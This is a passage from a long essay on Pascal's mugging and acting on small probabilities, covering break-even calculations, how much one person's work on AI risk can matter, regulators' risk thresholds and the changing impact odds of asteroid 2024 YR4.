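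Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which he takes to mean a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 on a typical flight. Airliners nevertheless carry more than one engine and can land if one fails. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before every flight they go over what to do if an engine stops during take-off. The chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight, so any one of these briefings is very unlikely to prevent a crash, yet nobody considers them a Pascal's mugging. Lewis makes a similar point about inspecting buildings, which collapse perhaps once in a million years of use.

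One objection is that airlines operate millions of flights a year, so if each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal failure, an airline regulator can be almost certain that one will happen somewhere each year. The risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once can't be averaged over many trials in this way.

One of Lewis's examples avoids this problem. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" asteroid hitting Earth at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. There is only one Earth to hit, and most people are glad that astronomers are looking for such asteroids. The example is imperfect because the same searches also find smaller, more frequent asteroids, and because searching is cheap. Still, it shows that people will pay something to deal with a single danger at those odds.

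He also admits that the figure depends on how one divides up the risk. By his rough estimate, crossing a road in Britain without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, but doing so once a day for 80 years raises the chance to roughly one in five. He therefore amends his claim to say that the worry about Pascal is misplaced if the risk reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. He leaves open whether a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ should be treated differently.

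Lewis adds that if people do over-insure against air crashes, the error is in the calculation, and a regulator could find it with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, reaches a compatible view on theoretical grounds. He finds it hard to state a principle that rules out mainstream efforts to prevent extinction without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He considers it equally naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at one chance in a quadrillion.

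If it can be sensible to act on a one-in-a-million chance, then a 1% chance is far too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is within ten years. Their answers were numbers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan finds these too high and would say perhaps 1% if forced to choose. But even 1% is not unusually small. About 1% of Americans are in prison or jail, and about 1% of people have schizophrenia. If a library gave away ice cream one day a week and a friend couldn't remember which day, nobody would call it Pascalian to stop by and check, though the chance of ice cream is only 14%.

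### Could a belief below 5% count as zero?

Lewis's examples are all based on frequencies, or at least on some physics. A bolder view accepts those cases but holds that a credence not based on a frequency may be treated as zero if it is below about 5%.

The case for this starts from what a probability refers to. We can base the probability of heads on a fair coin's two sides, and the probability of an asteroid strike on craters that geologists can count and date. A person who gives 3% to the claim that some untried technology will kill everyone has nothing comparable to count. Her 3% describes her own state of mind, which is imprecise. She could not say whether a cup of coffee is worth $2.50 or $2.51 to her. She also could not tell a belief of 57.4% from one of 57.5%, which is why people mostly report their beliefs in round numbers. If the smallest difference she can detect is about five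 percentage points, her two lowest options are 0% and 5%, and 0% is more accurate for a claim to which she gives almost no credence.

The view also explains how people respond to a mugger. People confronted by him in an alley simply don't believe him, and they don't experience this as a belief of one in 10 quadrillion. Someone who does claim a credence of one in a billion cannot explain why it shouldn't be a trillion times smaller, even though the difference might mean that she ought to change careers. A decision that depends on a distinction she cannot make seems to have no basis.

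Against numbers like one in a billion, this is a good argument. It fails at 5%, for several reasons.

First, people can distinguish small credences by comparison even when they can't by introspection. Suppose someone can choose between winning £1,000 if the claim is true and winning £1,000 if she draws the only red ball from a bag of 100. If she prefers the bag, her credence is below 1%. If she prefers to bet on the claim, it is above 1%, and repeating the choice with a bag of 20 tests whether it is also above 5%. The method becomes less reliable with larger bags and fails at 10⁻¹⁸, but it still works for credences well below the proposed line.

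Being unable to tell small probabilities apart is also no reason to round them down to zero. If someone can tell only that her credence lies between 0% and 5%, zero is at one end of that range, and something near the middle is a better guess. Similarly, a letter too light to register on a bathroom scale still has weight, which matters to someone who has to post 10,000 of them.

A forager might be 97% sure that a mushroom is edible, based on the look of its gills and her memory of a book rather than on frequency data. The 5% rule would let her treat the remaining 3% as zero and eat the mushroom. Almost everyone would rightly refuse to eat it.

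This rule has a higher threshold than Buffon's, so ignored risks also add up faster. Ten unrelated dangers at 4% each give about a one in three chance that at least one happens, and someone following the rule would ignore all ten.

The argument's remaining point is a warning about numbers with little support. That is a reason to examine a 3% estimate and perhaps to correct it, up or down.

### The break-even probability

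Whether a given risk is worth acting on depends on what acting costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a share s of the risk of a loss L, and let p be the baseline risk, the probability that the loss happens if one does nothing. The precaution lowers the probability of the loss by p × s, so on average it saves p × s × L. It pays for itself when that is more than C, which means when

p > C / (s × L).

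The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

A precaution that costs £1 million and halves the chance of a £100 million loss breaks even if the chance of the loss without it is 2%, because 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02.

| Baseline risk | Average loss avoided | After paying £1m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5m | £4m better off |
| 2% | £1m | Even |
| 1% | £0.5m | £0.5m worse off |

So the precaution is worth buying at 10% but not at 1%, because at 1% it is too expensive for the protection it gives. An equally effective version costing £400,000 would break even at 0.8%, so it would be worth buying at 1%. If the possible loss were £1 billion, the original version would break even at 0.2%.

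This calculation treats every pound as equally important. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost £100 million might reasonably buy the protection even at 1%, much as households pay more for home insurance than they get back in claims on average. Accounting for the risk of bankruptcy lowers the break-even probability somewhat, but the decision still depends on the estimate.

This dependence is a useful test for Pascalian reasoning, and it helps with an objection that one of Yudkowsky's critics raised in reply to him. The critic pointed out that Pascal began with even odds on God's existence, but any other odds would have supported his argument equally well. Similarly, a swindler might say there is a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His audience might not believe the 50% but pay anyway because the stakes are so large. They would still be accepting a Pascalian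 argument, despite the high probability he quoted.

The critic seems right that an argument can quote a high probability and still be a Pascal's mugging. The test is whether the recommendation would change if the probability turned out to be a thousand times smaller. The buyer of the £1 million precaution would drop it. If an advocate for some cause says 10%, hears a good argument for 0.01%, and recommends the same sacrifice as before, then the recommendation didn't depend on the 10%. Arguments about real catastrophes can pass or fail this test, depending on whether the person making them has a break-even probability in mind and would stop recommending the sacrifice below it.

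### One choice under rival theories

The theories discussed earlier disagree about tiny probabilities. The following case tests whether they also disagree about 1%. A government can sacrifice one life for certain to eliminate a risk to 10²⁰ people, nearly all of them in the distant future. The table shows the average number of lives saved at four levels of risk, and whether the government should make the sacrifice under each theory. The bounded theory uses the same formula as before with its sign reversed, so no loss can be worse than the loss of a trillion lives counted one by one. The last two columns show the results of ignoring probabilities below Buffon's threshold and below the 5% rule's threshold, respectively.

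| Risk | Expected value, no limit | Losses bounded at 10¹² | Ignore below 1 in 10,000 | Ignore below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁹: yes | About 10¹¹: yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 10¹⁸: yes | About 10¹⁰: yes | Yes | No |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁴: yes | About 10⁶: yes | No | No |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 100: yes | About 10⁻⁶: no | No | No |

At a 10% chance of catastrophe, all the theories recommend sacrificing one life to protect 10²⁰ people. At 1%, only the 5% rule refuses, which means letting 10²⁰ people face a 1% risk of death to spare one person. The more familiar theories disagree only at lower probabilities. Someone following Buffon would stop recommending the sacrifice somewhere between 1% and one in a million, while Monton, whose threshold is near 1 in 2 quadrillion, would still recommend it at one in a million. At 10⁻¹⁸, which is the Pascal's mugging case, only unlimited expected value still recommends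 it.

Martin Smith's rule has no column because it doesn't depend on the size of the probability. Unless they rely on a rule like his, people who reject the mugger on any of the usual grounds still have to act on a 1% or 10% chance of catastrophe. According to *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues more generally that discounting very small probabilities protects people from the mugger without undermining longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

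### How much to give up at 1%

The table considers a sacrifice of only one life. For larger sacrifices the rules disagree, even with the risk fixed at 1%. Unlimited expected value would justify sacrificing up to 10¹⁸ lives, and adding Buffon's threshold leaves that limit the same, since 1% is above the threshold. If losses are bounded at a trillion lives, the limit is about ten billion, which is still more than everybody now alive. If only the eight billion people alive today count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, the limit is 80 million. The highest of these limits is about ten billion times the lowest.

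So a good part of the disagreement over 1% is about the size of the loss. A reader of Brennan's essay says that critics who bring up Pascal have often been misunderstood on this point. They may accept that extinction is quite likely, but they think the enormous future it would prevent, with septillions of inhabitants (a septillion is 10²⁴), is improbable. They object to multiplying that small probability by that huge number until nothing else matters. The reader adds that a high risk of near-term extinction makes a vast future less likely, so large estimates of the danger strengthen the objection.

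This is a fair criticism of some arguments. A 10% risk of killing all eight billion people alive today is 800 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort even without counting future generations, as the reader accepts. But claims that preventing extinction outweighs every other good, however slightly an action reduces the risk, do depend on counting future generations, and for those claims Pascal's mugging may be a real concern.

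Large numbers can also dominate a decision when nobody doubts them. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* defends an argument about insects, of which there are about 10¹⁸. According to the argument, even at a 10% credence that insects feel intense pain, they account for nearly all the expected intense pain in the world. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. By any of the standards above they were wrong, since 10% is a large probability and the insects certainly exist. Their discomfort is still understandable, because almost all of their concern for suffering would go to insects on the basis of a belief they think is probably false. Expected value reasoning allows this, so anyone who objects needs a reason other than low probability, such as caution about risk, a limit on how far suffering adds up across individuals, or doubt about how strongly an insect can feel.

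Lewis similarly leaves open whether reducing such risks is the best use of a person's time. He says it depends on how one values the future and on what else the effort could achieve. Even someone who thinks a 1% chance is clearly worth acting on may find a better use for their next pound.

The commenter who would not build a life around a 10% chance was asked what they would do if an approaching asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, it might be possible to stop it, and nobody was doing anything about it. The commenter said they would keep working on friendly AI while "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side".

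## Does the chance of catastrophe matter, or the chance of preventing it?

If an asteroid has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, that 10% is the baseline risk. Screaming about it helps only if someone who can deflect it listens, so the screaming might lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point or not at all. That reduction is the difference made. The government that could eliminate a risk by sacrificing one life didn't need to distinguish the two, because they were equal. For one person with a career or $1,000 to spend, the difference made is usually much smaller than the baseline risk.

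### God's coin

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks both sides of a common argument about AI are wrong about which probability matters. Some people call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be one because p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is high.

Thornley tests that reply with a story. At the end of time, God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he's telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

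Nobody would find that persuasive, and a simple formula explains why:

expected benefit = difference made × value at stake.

If a bajillion is a quadrillion (10¹⁵), paying lowers the chance of hell by half of 10⁻¹⁵, because it changes the outcome only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. If the chance of hell were 1%, paying would lower it by a hundredth of 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody can lower a risk by more than its baseline, but raising the baseline from 1% to 50% only multiplies a tiny reduction by 50. One reader added that the story doesn't need God, since the stranger's offer would still be a mugging if the coin were replaced with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting Earth.

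As in Kosonen's case of the person who already has some chance of heaven, ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't justify refusing this mugger, because hell has a probability of about 50% whether or not you pay. To justify refusing, you have to apply the threshold to how much paying changes that probability. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) points out that a donor who ignores her tiny chance of preventing extinction must also apply the threshold to the difference she makes. But under this version of the rule, each of the 100,000 asteroid-defence operators should leave their system switched off.

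### How much can one person do?

Thornley doesn't think working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't that small. He argues that the outcome is still very unsettled, and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these leaders indirectly.

That is higher than one in a bajillion, but so is almost any probability. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message gets through once in 100 million attempts, and even then it may not change what happens. One of Thornley's readers thinks the chain is often shorter, since politicians and their staff are fairly easy to meet and many already distrust large technology companies. A reader of Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, who works in AI safety, thinks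 the best argument for calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging is that a typical person's influence could be vanishingly small even if the danger is not. Neither reader gives a number for this chance.

A high baseline risk is a better answer when the question is what a government should do. Another reader said that this is usually the question, and that people who cite a high risk take for granted that strong public action would reduce it. Someone, probably Thornley, agreed in a reply. If the risk is high, it is fairly safe to assume that the US government or the world as a whole has a good chance of averting it. But the assumption that one worried person also has a good chance is far too doubtful to leave unstated.

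### The average and the next person

Suppose 10,000 people work on some danger and lower its probability from 10% to 9%. On average, each person lowers it by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, each person saves an expected 8,000 lives. Lewis still regards a precaution as ordinary prudence at odds of about one in a million.

Someone deciding whether to become the 10,001st person needs to know how much further the risk would fall if she joined, which may differ from the average reduction per person. Perhaps the first 1,000 people did the most useful work and lowered the risk from 10% to 9.3%, a reduction of seven in a million each. The other 9,000 then lowered it by only 0.3 points, or one in three million each, and she would probably lower it by even less. She could also contribute more than the average. If a warning system needs ten engineers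 and has nine, it won't work until a tenth joins.

Her effect also depends on what would happen without her. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who sees a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one to do good. She saves the child's life, but the child would have been at least as safe if she had stayed on the bank. Similarly, a person who takes a job that somebody equally good would have taken may do valuable work and make almost no difference.

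*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* tries to quantify this with three models that it calls extremely naive. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe.

| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk | 10 |
| Diminishing returns | The first 100,000 people remove 20 points, with each doubling worth the same | 49 |
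| Unequal talent | The first 350 people removed 10 points, and a tenth of them did 90% of it | Mean 286, median 31 |

In the diminishing-returns model, the first 350 people have already removed about 10 percentage points of risk, an average of roughly 290 microdooms each. The next person averts 49, about a sixth as much. In the unequal model, the mean is nine times the median, and even someone at the 90th percentile, with 269 microdooms, falls below the mean. A newcomer who expects to have the average effect is therefore likely to overestimate her own, unless she has reason to think she is exceptional.

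The field has also grown. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts it at 1,000 to 2,000 people, and at that size the diminishing-returns model gives the next person only 9 to 17 microdooms. That is still a large effect if the model is roughly right, but the model assumes that the work removes many percentage points of risk, which most sceptics doubt.

### What a vote is worth

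A voter in a US presidential election has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, the total is $33 billion and the vote is worth $3,300 on average. Few people would call it Pascalian to spend an hour voting.

Elections also show that one more person has the most effect when the outcome could go either way, and almost none when it is nearly certain. On a committee of 101 people, each member's average share of the decision is about 1%, but a member's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly. If each of them independently has an even chance of voting yes, that happens about 8% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, it happens about 1% of the time, and at 70% only about once in 77,000. It therefore matters whether Thornley is right that the future of AI is unsettled.

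The comparison doesn't show that anyone should choose a career because of a 1 in 10 million chance, since a career takes far more time and effort than voting. People also vote out of duty, or to add to a party's total, and these reasons apply even if the result is never close.

### A small share of a promising project

Yudkowsky says he rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when reasoning about human extinction. A reader of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* asked whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, since MIRI might have a fair chance of reducing the danger but $100 would improve that chance only very slightly. Yudkowsky replied that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra unit of work adds only a little to the probability of success, and that this isn't Pascal's wager. It would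 be Pascal's wager if the whole route to success were very improbable and someone used the size of the payoff to end any discussion of where the next dollar should go.

Expected value alone doesn't support this distinction. Suppose a $100 million programme would lower the risk of some catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Each $100 is a millionth of the budget, so on average it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million. Now suppose an inventor asks for $100 to finish a device that has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Giving $100 to the programme has the same expected benefit as giving it to the inventor.

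The two cases differ when many people give. A million gifts to the programme lower the risk by the full 10 percentage points, but a million gifts to the inventor leave the chance of success at 1 in 10 million, because his device works for all the donors or for none. The stranger in the alley is like the inventor, because if he is lying, giving him a million wallets achieves no more than giving him one. A reader of Thornley's post imagined a version in which a huge number of payments would make heaven certain, and pointed out that it would then be foolish to make none of them.

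But small chances can also add up when every route is improbable, as they did for the asteroid defences, each of which could succeed where the others missed. So the useful question about a tiny probability is whether all the efforts would fail for the same reason. This can happen in respectable research too, since the work of 10,000 people may all come to nothing if it rests on one mistaken assumption.

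### When help does harm

Every action considered so far either helps or does nothing, but real projects can also backfire. People who work on AI risk disagree about which well-regarded projects are making the danger worse.

Suppose a project has a probability h of helping, in which case it lowers the risk by a. Otherwise it raises the risk by b. The difference made is then

h × a − (1 − h) × b,

which is positive only if h is greater than b / (a + b). The table uses millionths of the total probability and counts the eight billion people alive today.

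| Chance that it helps | Risk removed if it helps | Risk added if it harms | Net reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | – | 5 | 40,000 |
| 60% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 60% | 5 | 10 | −1 | −8,000 |

The project in the last row will probably help, but it causes a net loss of 8,000 lives on average because the harm if it goes wrong is twice the benefit if it works. It would need more than a two in three chance of helping to be worth doing. High stakes are no reason to go ahead in such a case, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

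The baseline risk can determine whether a disruptive action raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a measure has a one-in-a-million chance of causing so much disruption that the risk of catastrophe becomes 50%. The measure lowers the risk by 0.4 in a million if the baseline is 90%, and raises it by the same amount if the baseline is 10%. Two people who agree about what the measure does should therefore give opposite advice if one puts the baseline risk at 90% and the other at 10%.

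### Preferring to be sure of helping

A person could accept all of these calculations and still not want to spend her life on something that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose she can give $10,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, which would save 80 lives. She could instead do work that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people. That would save 8,000 lives on average, but has a 99.9999% chance of saving nobody.

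Greaves and colleagues call someone's preference for the 80 lives "difference-making risk aversion" if it comes from a dislike of risk in what that person achieves. They argue that people with this preference are not acting purely for the good of others. Caution about how the world turns out is different, and may well favour preventing catastrophes.

One of their examples involves a coin toss. The table shows how good the world will be and, in brackets, the difference the agent makes compared with doing nothing.

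| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 (+10) | 10 (+10) |
| Option B | 10 (0) | 25 (+25) |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, so it is better. But compared with doing nothing, A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has a 50% chance of making a difference of 25 and a 50% chance of making none. Someone who values the difference she makes at its square root scores A at about 3.2 and B at 2.5, so she chooses A, which is worse for everyone else.

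*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs, including one that sorts the outcomes before comparing them. Doing nothing gives 0 at worst and 10 at best, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 25. When she compares worst with worst and best with best, A adds 10 in each case while B adds 10 and 15, so she now chooses B. With this change she can still dislike long shots, but she never picks a stochastically dominated option.

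The repair doesn't help when several people act together. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does some minor harm, say a tenth as bad as a death. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Each prefers to be sure of helping, so both choose the safe project, for a total benefit worth 3.8 lives. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have saved four for certain. Neither holds a false belief or wants a different outcome for the world, so Greaves and colleagues blame the worse result on the preference for being sure of helping. They admit this argument isn't conclusive, because someone could insist that good motives sometimes lead groups to bad results.

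These are invented cases, and a choice between malaria and extinction needn't resemble them. Tarsney's work on background uncertainty suggests that the resemblance depends on the odds. He roughly estimates that a long shot with odds better than about one in a billion can stochastically dominate a safe alternative. The woman who prefers saving 80 lives to a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion may therefore be choosing a dominated option. Greaves and colleagues also describe Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. At those odds, she can probably give to global health without choosing a dominated option.

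Greaves and colleagues suspect that people really want a meaningful life. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one whose money makes no difference may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. They think this desire fits poorly with the aim of helping others, which was supposed to provide the meaning, but they don't claim that the desire is wrong. Their explanation seems incomplete. If a foundation moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to insects it thought had a 1% chance of being able to feel anything, many onlookers would protest that the money was almost certainly doing no good, even though the meaning of their own lives was not at stake.

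Rio and Renzo could avoid their loss by caring about the difference they make together, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then stop at two. If the woman choosing between careers counts herself as one of 10,000 people who could lower a risk from 10% to 9%, her group has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. The group would still most likely achieve nothing, and it could save 800,000 lives by giving to the charity instead. A cautious group might choose the charity, but it would give up a 1% chance of saving eight billion people.

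## Where do institutions draw the line between negligible and serious risks?

Safety regulators have to publish their risk thresholds, which range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. The range is this wide partly because some thresholds cover a year, some a lifetime and some an hour of flight.

### Converting between periods

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p each year, as long as it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens within n years is

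1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A chance P over n years converts to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

| Chance per year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% |

Multiplying a small annual risk by the number of years gives roughly the risk over the whole period, and dividing converts it back, so 10% in a century is about 0.1% a year. This is inaccurate for larger risks, because each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. A risk of 1% a year therefore comes to less than 100% in a century.

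The formula also assumes that the rate is known. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The chance for next year is still 1%, but the chance for the century is only 43%, because there is a 50% chance of no danger at all. Some dangers, such as an asteroid that can hit Earth only on one particular day, have no yearly rate.

### Limits on deaths, cancers and crashes

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial dangers in Britain, sets out its risk limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The table compares them with figures from three American agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the cleanup of polluted land.

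| Figure | Whose risk | Period | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: 1 in 1,000 | A worker's risk of death | A year | HSE treats the risk as unacceptable, and considers a ban if nothing will reduce it |
| HSE: 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit | A year | The same |
| HSE: 1 in 5,000 | An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people | A year | The same |
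| EPA: 1 in 10,000 | Extra cancer risk of a heavily exposed person at a polluted site | A lifetime | EPA generally calls for action to reduce the risk |
| FAA: 1 in a billion | Everyone aboard an airliner, from one kind of failure | An hour of flight | The manufacturer must improve the design before the FAA approves it |
| NRC: about 1 in a million | Accidental death of a person living near a reactor | A year | Nothing automatic; the goal guides the NRC's own rules |

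HSE's limits mark where a risk becomes intolerable, not where it stops being negligible. A second line, at 1 in a million a year, marks where a risk becomes broadly acceptable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, explains that risks in the wide region between the two are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. There, the decision depends on what a further precaution would cost, much as in the break-even calculation.

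HSE says that its upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks far below them. It expects good practice whatever the estimated risk, so a dangerous machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. Outright bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and vaporises so readily that exposure is very hard to control. HSE was reorganising its guidance in 2025 but had no plans to change these principles.

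Cost also explains why the limits for new projects are stricter. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where residents' risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing planning permission costs less than rebuilding a plant that already has neighbours. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* reports a similar distinction in the Netherlands, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones.

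Some of these thresholds look less strict over longer periods. A worker who spent 40 years at HSE's limit would have a 3.9% chance of being killed by the job. Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk was a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that day. Someone who faced that risk every day would have a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, over 350 times the annual risk that HSE considers intolerable for the public.

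EPA's 1 in 10,000 covers a lifetime, whereas HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year. Over 70 years, HSE's limit allows a 0.7% chance of death, which is 70 times EPA's figure, even though EPA counts cancers that patients survive. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so EPA's figure would raise a person's risk from about 40% to 40.01%. The estimates behind EPA's figure are upper bounds, and according to Open University teaching material, the actual risk could be far lower than such an estimate, or zero.

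EPA doesn't treat its own figure as a sharp boundary either. The directive its staff use to decide when a site needs cleaning up allows a risk around 1 in 10,000 if local conditions justify it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Risk Characterization*, officials may also act on risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, but have to explain why. Other American rules use 1 in a million. Kelly (1991) found it hard to think of a more widely used criterion in the country's environmental law, and argued that its scientific and economic basis needed another look. Radiation rules were much looser. Sadowitz and Graham, in *Permitted Residual Cancer Risks*, calculated that lifetime exposure at one international guideline level would add a cancer risk of about 3 in 1,000, 30 times EPA's upper figure.

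The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the aviation figure to an estimate that faulty aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could kill everyone aboard, so they allowed each a probability of 1 in a billion per hour. FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines such an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

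That definition allows more risk than it seems to. According to a calculation on MathPages, a failure with a probability of exactly 1 in a billion per hour has a 1% chance of happening in 10 million flight hours. If all 100 failures were at that limit, the chance of at least one over the same period would be 63%, just as a 1% annual risk adds up to 63% over a century.

In 1986, the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. It also aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had exactly that chance, the chance of such damage somewhere would be about 4% a year.

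None of these limits concerns a danger to humanity as a whole. HSE's limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people comes nearest.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a test case for a 1% threshold. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle et al., 2026) reports that the monitoring centres immediately found a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

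The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks objects that might hit Earth and issues warnings about them, while the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers how spacecraft might deflect them. Under SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, IAWN issues a warning when an object over 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Also above 1%, SMPAG starts to plan possible missions if the object is over 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years. Planning for evacuations and other measures on the ground begins only above 10%, for objects over 20 metres wide that could hit within 20 years. SMPAG describes the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late.

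The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% in late January 2025. On 29 January, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put it at 1.3%. According to the notice, the figure might rise to a couple of tens of per cent by April but was more likely to fall back below 1%. The United Nations sent the warning to its 193 member states for the first time in its history, according to IAWN (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) reported that SMPAG decided to keep monitoring the asteroid before doing anything else because its size and impact probability were both so close to the thresholds.

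NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, and ESA's own estimate peaked at 2.8%, according to *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (ESA, 2025). Then astronomers used some of the largest telescopes on Earth to measure the asteroid's position more precisely. Sky at Night Magazine reported that the probability fell to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% the next day. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and ended the alert.

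Meanwhile, the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose from about 1% in February 2025 (Smithsonian Magazine) to 3.8% and then 4.3% (EarthSky, 2026). The last figure is over four times the level that triggers a warning for Earth. But IAWN's steering committee concluded in February 2026 that impacts elsewhere don't require a formal alert, though a threat to people in space might justify one. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice that month, NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 21,200 km.

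### Why the estimated chance of an impact can rise before a miss

In both cases the estimate rose before it fell sharply, although the asteroid was always going to miss. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) described this pattern as typical 14 years before the discovery of 2024 YR4.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers needed to estimate the earlier probability of an impact. The asteroid's possible positions in December 2032 can be marked along a line, and it would hit the Moon if it passed through a 2,630 km strip of that line. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate of its position was 8,500 km from the near edge of the strip, with a standard error of 23,000 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of an impact was 4.2%, close to the official 4.3%.

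The next table keeps the best estimate where it was and changes only the standard error.

| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 50,000 km | 2.1% |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

When the error is large, better measurements mostly rule out positions far from the Moon, so the strip of positions that would lead to an impact becomes a larger share of those left. Once the error is smaller than the distance from the best estimate to the strip, further measurements rule out an impact. In reality, the new observations cut the error to 720 km and moved the best estimate to about 20,100 km from the strip, or 28 standard errors.

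While the estimated chance of an Earth impact was still climbing, the statistician Thomas Lumley explained in *Low-flying rocks* (2025) that, if the estimates are sound, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates must equal today's. Some of those possibilities are near zero, so others must be higher than today's figure. If the estimate stood at 1.3% and the next observations could only raise it to 3.1% or cut it to zero, the chance of a rise would be 1.3/3.1, or 42%. A run of increases is therefore no reason to expect another, because astronomers who expected the figure to rise on average should already have raised it.

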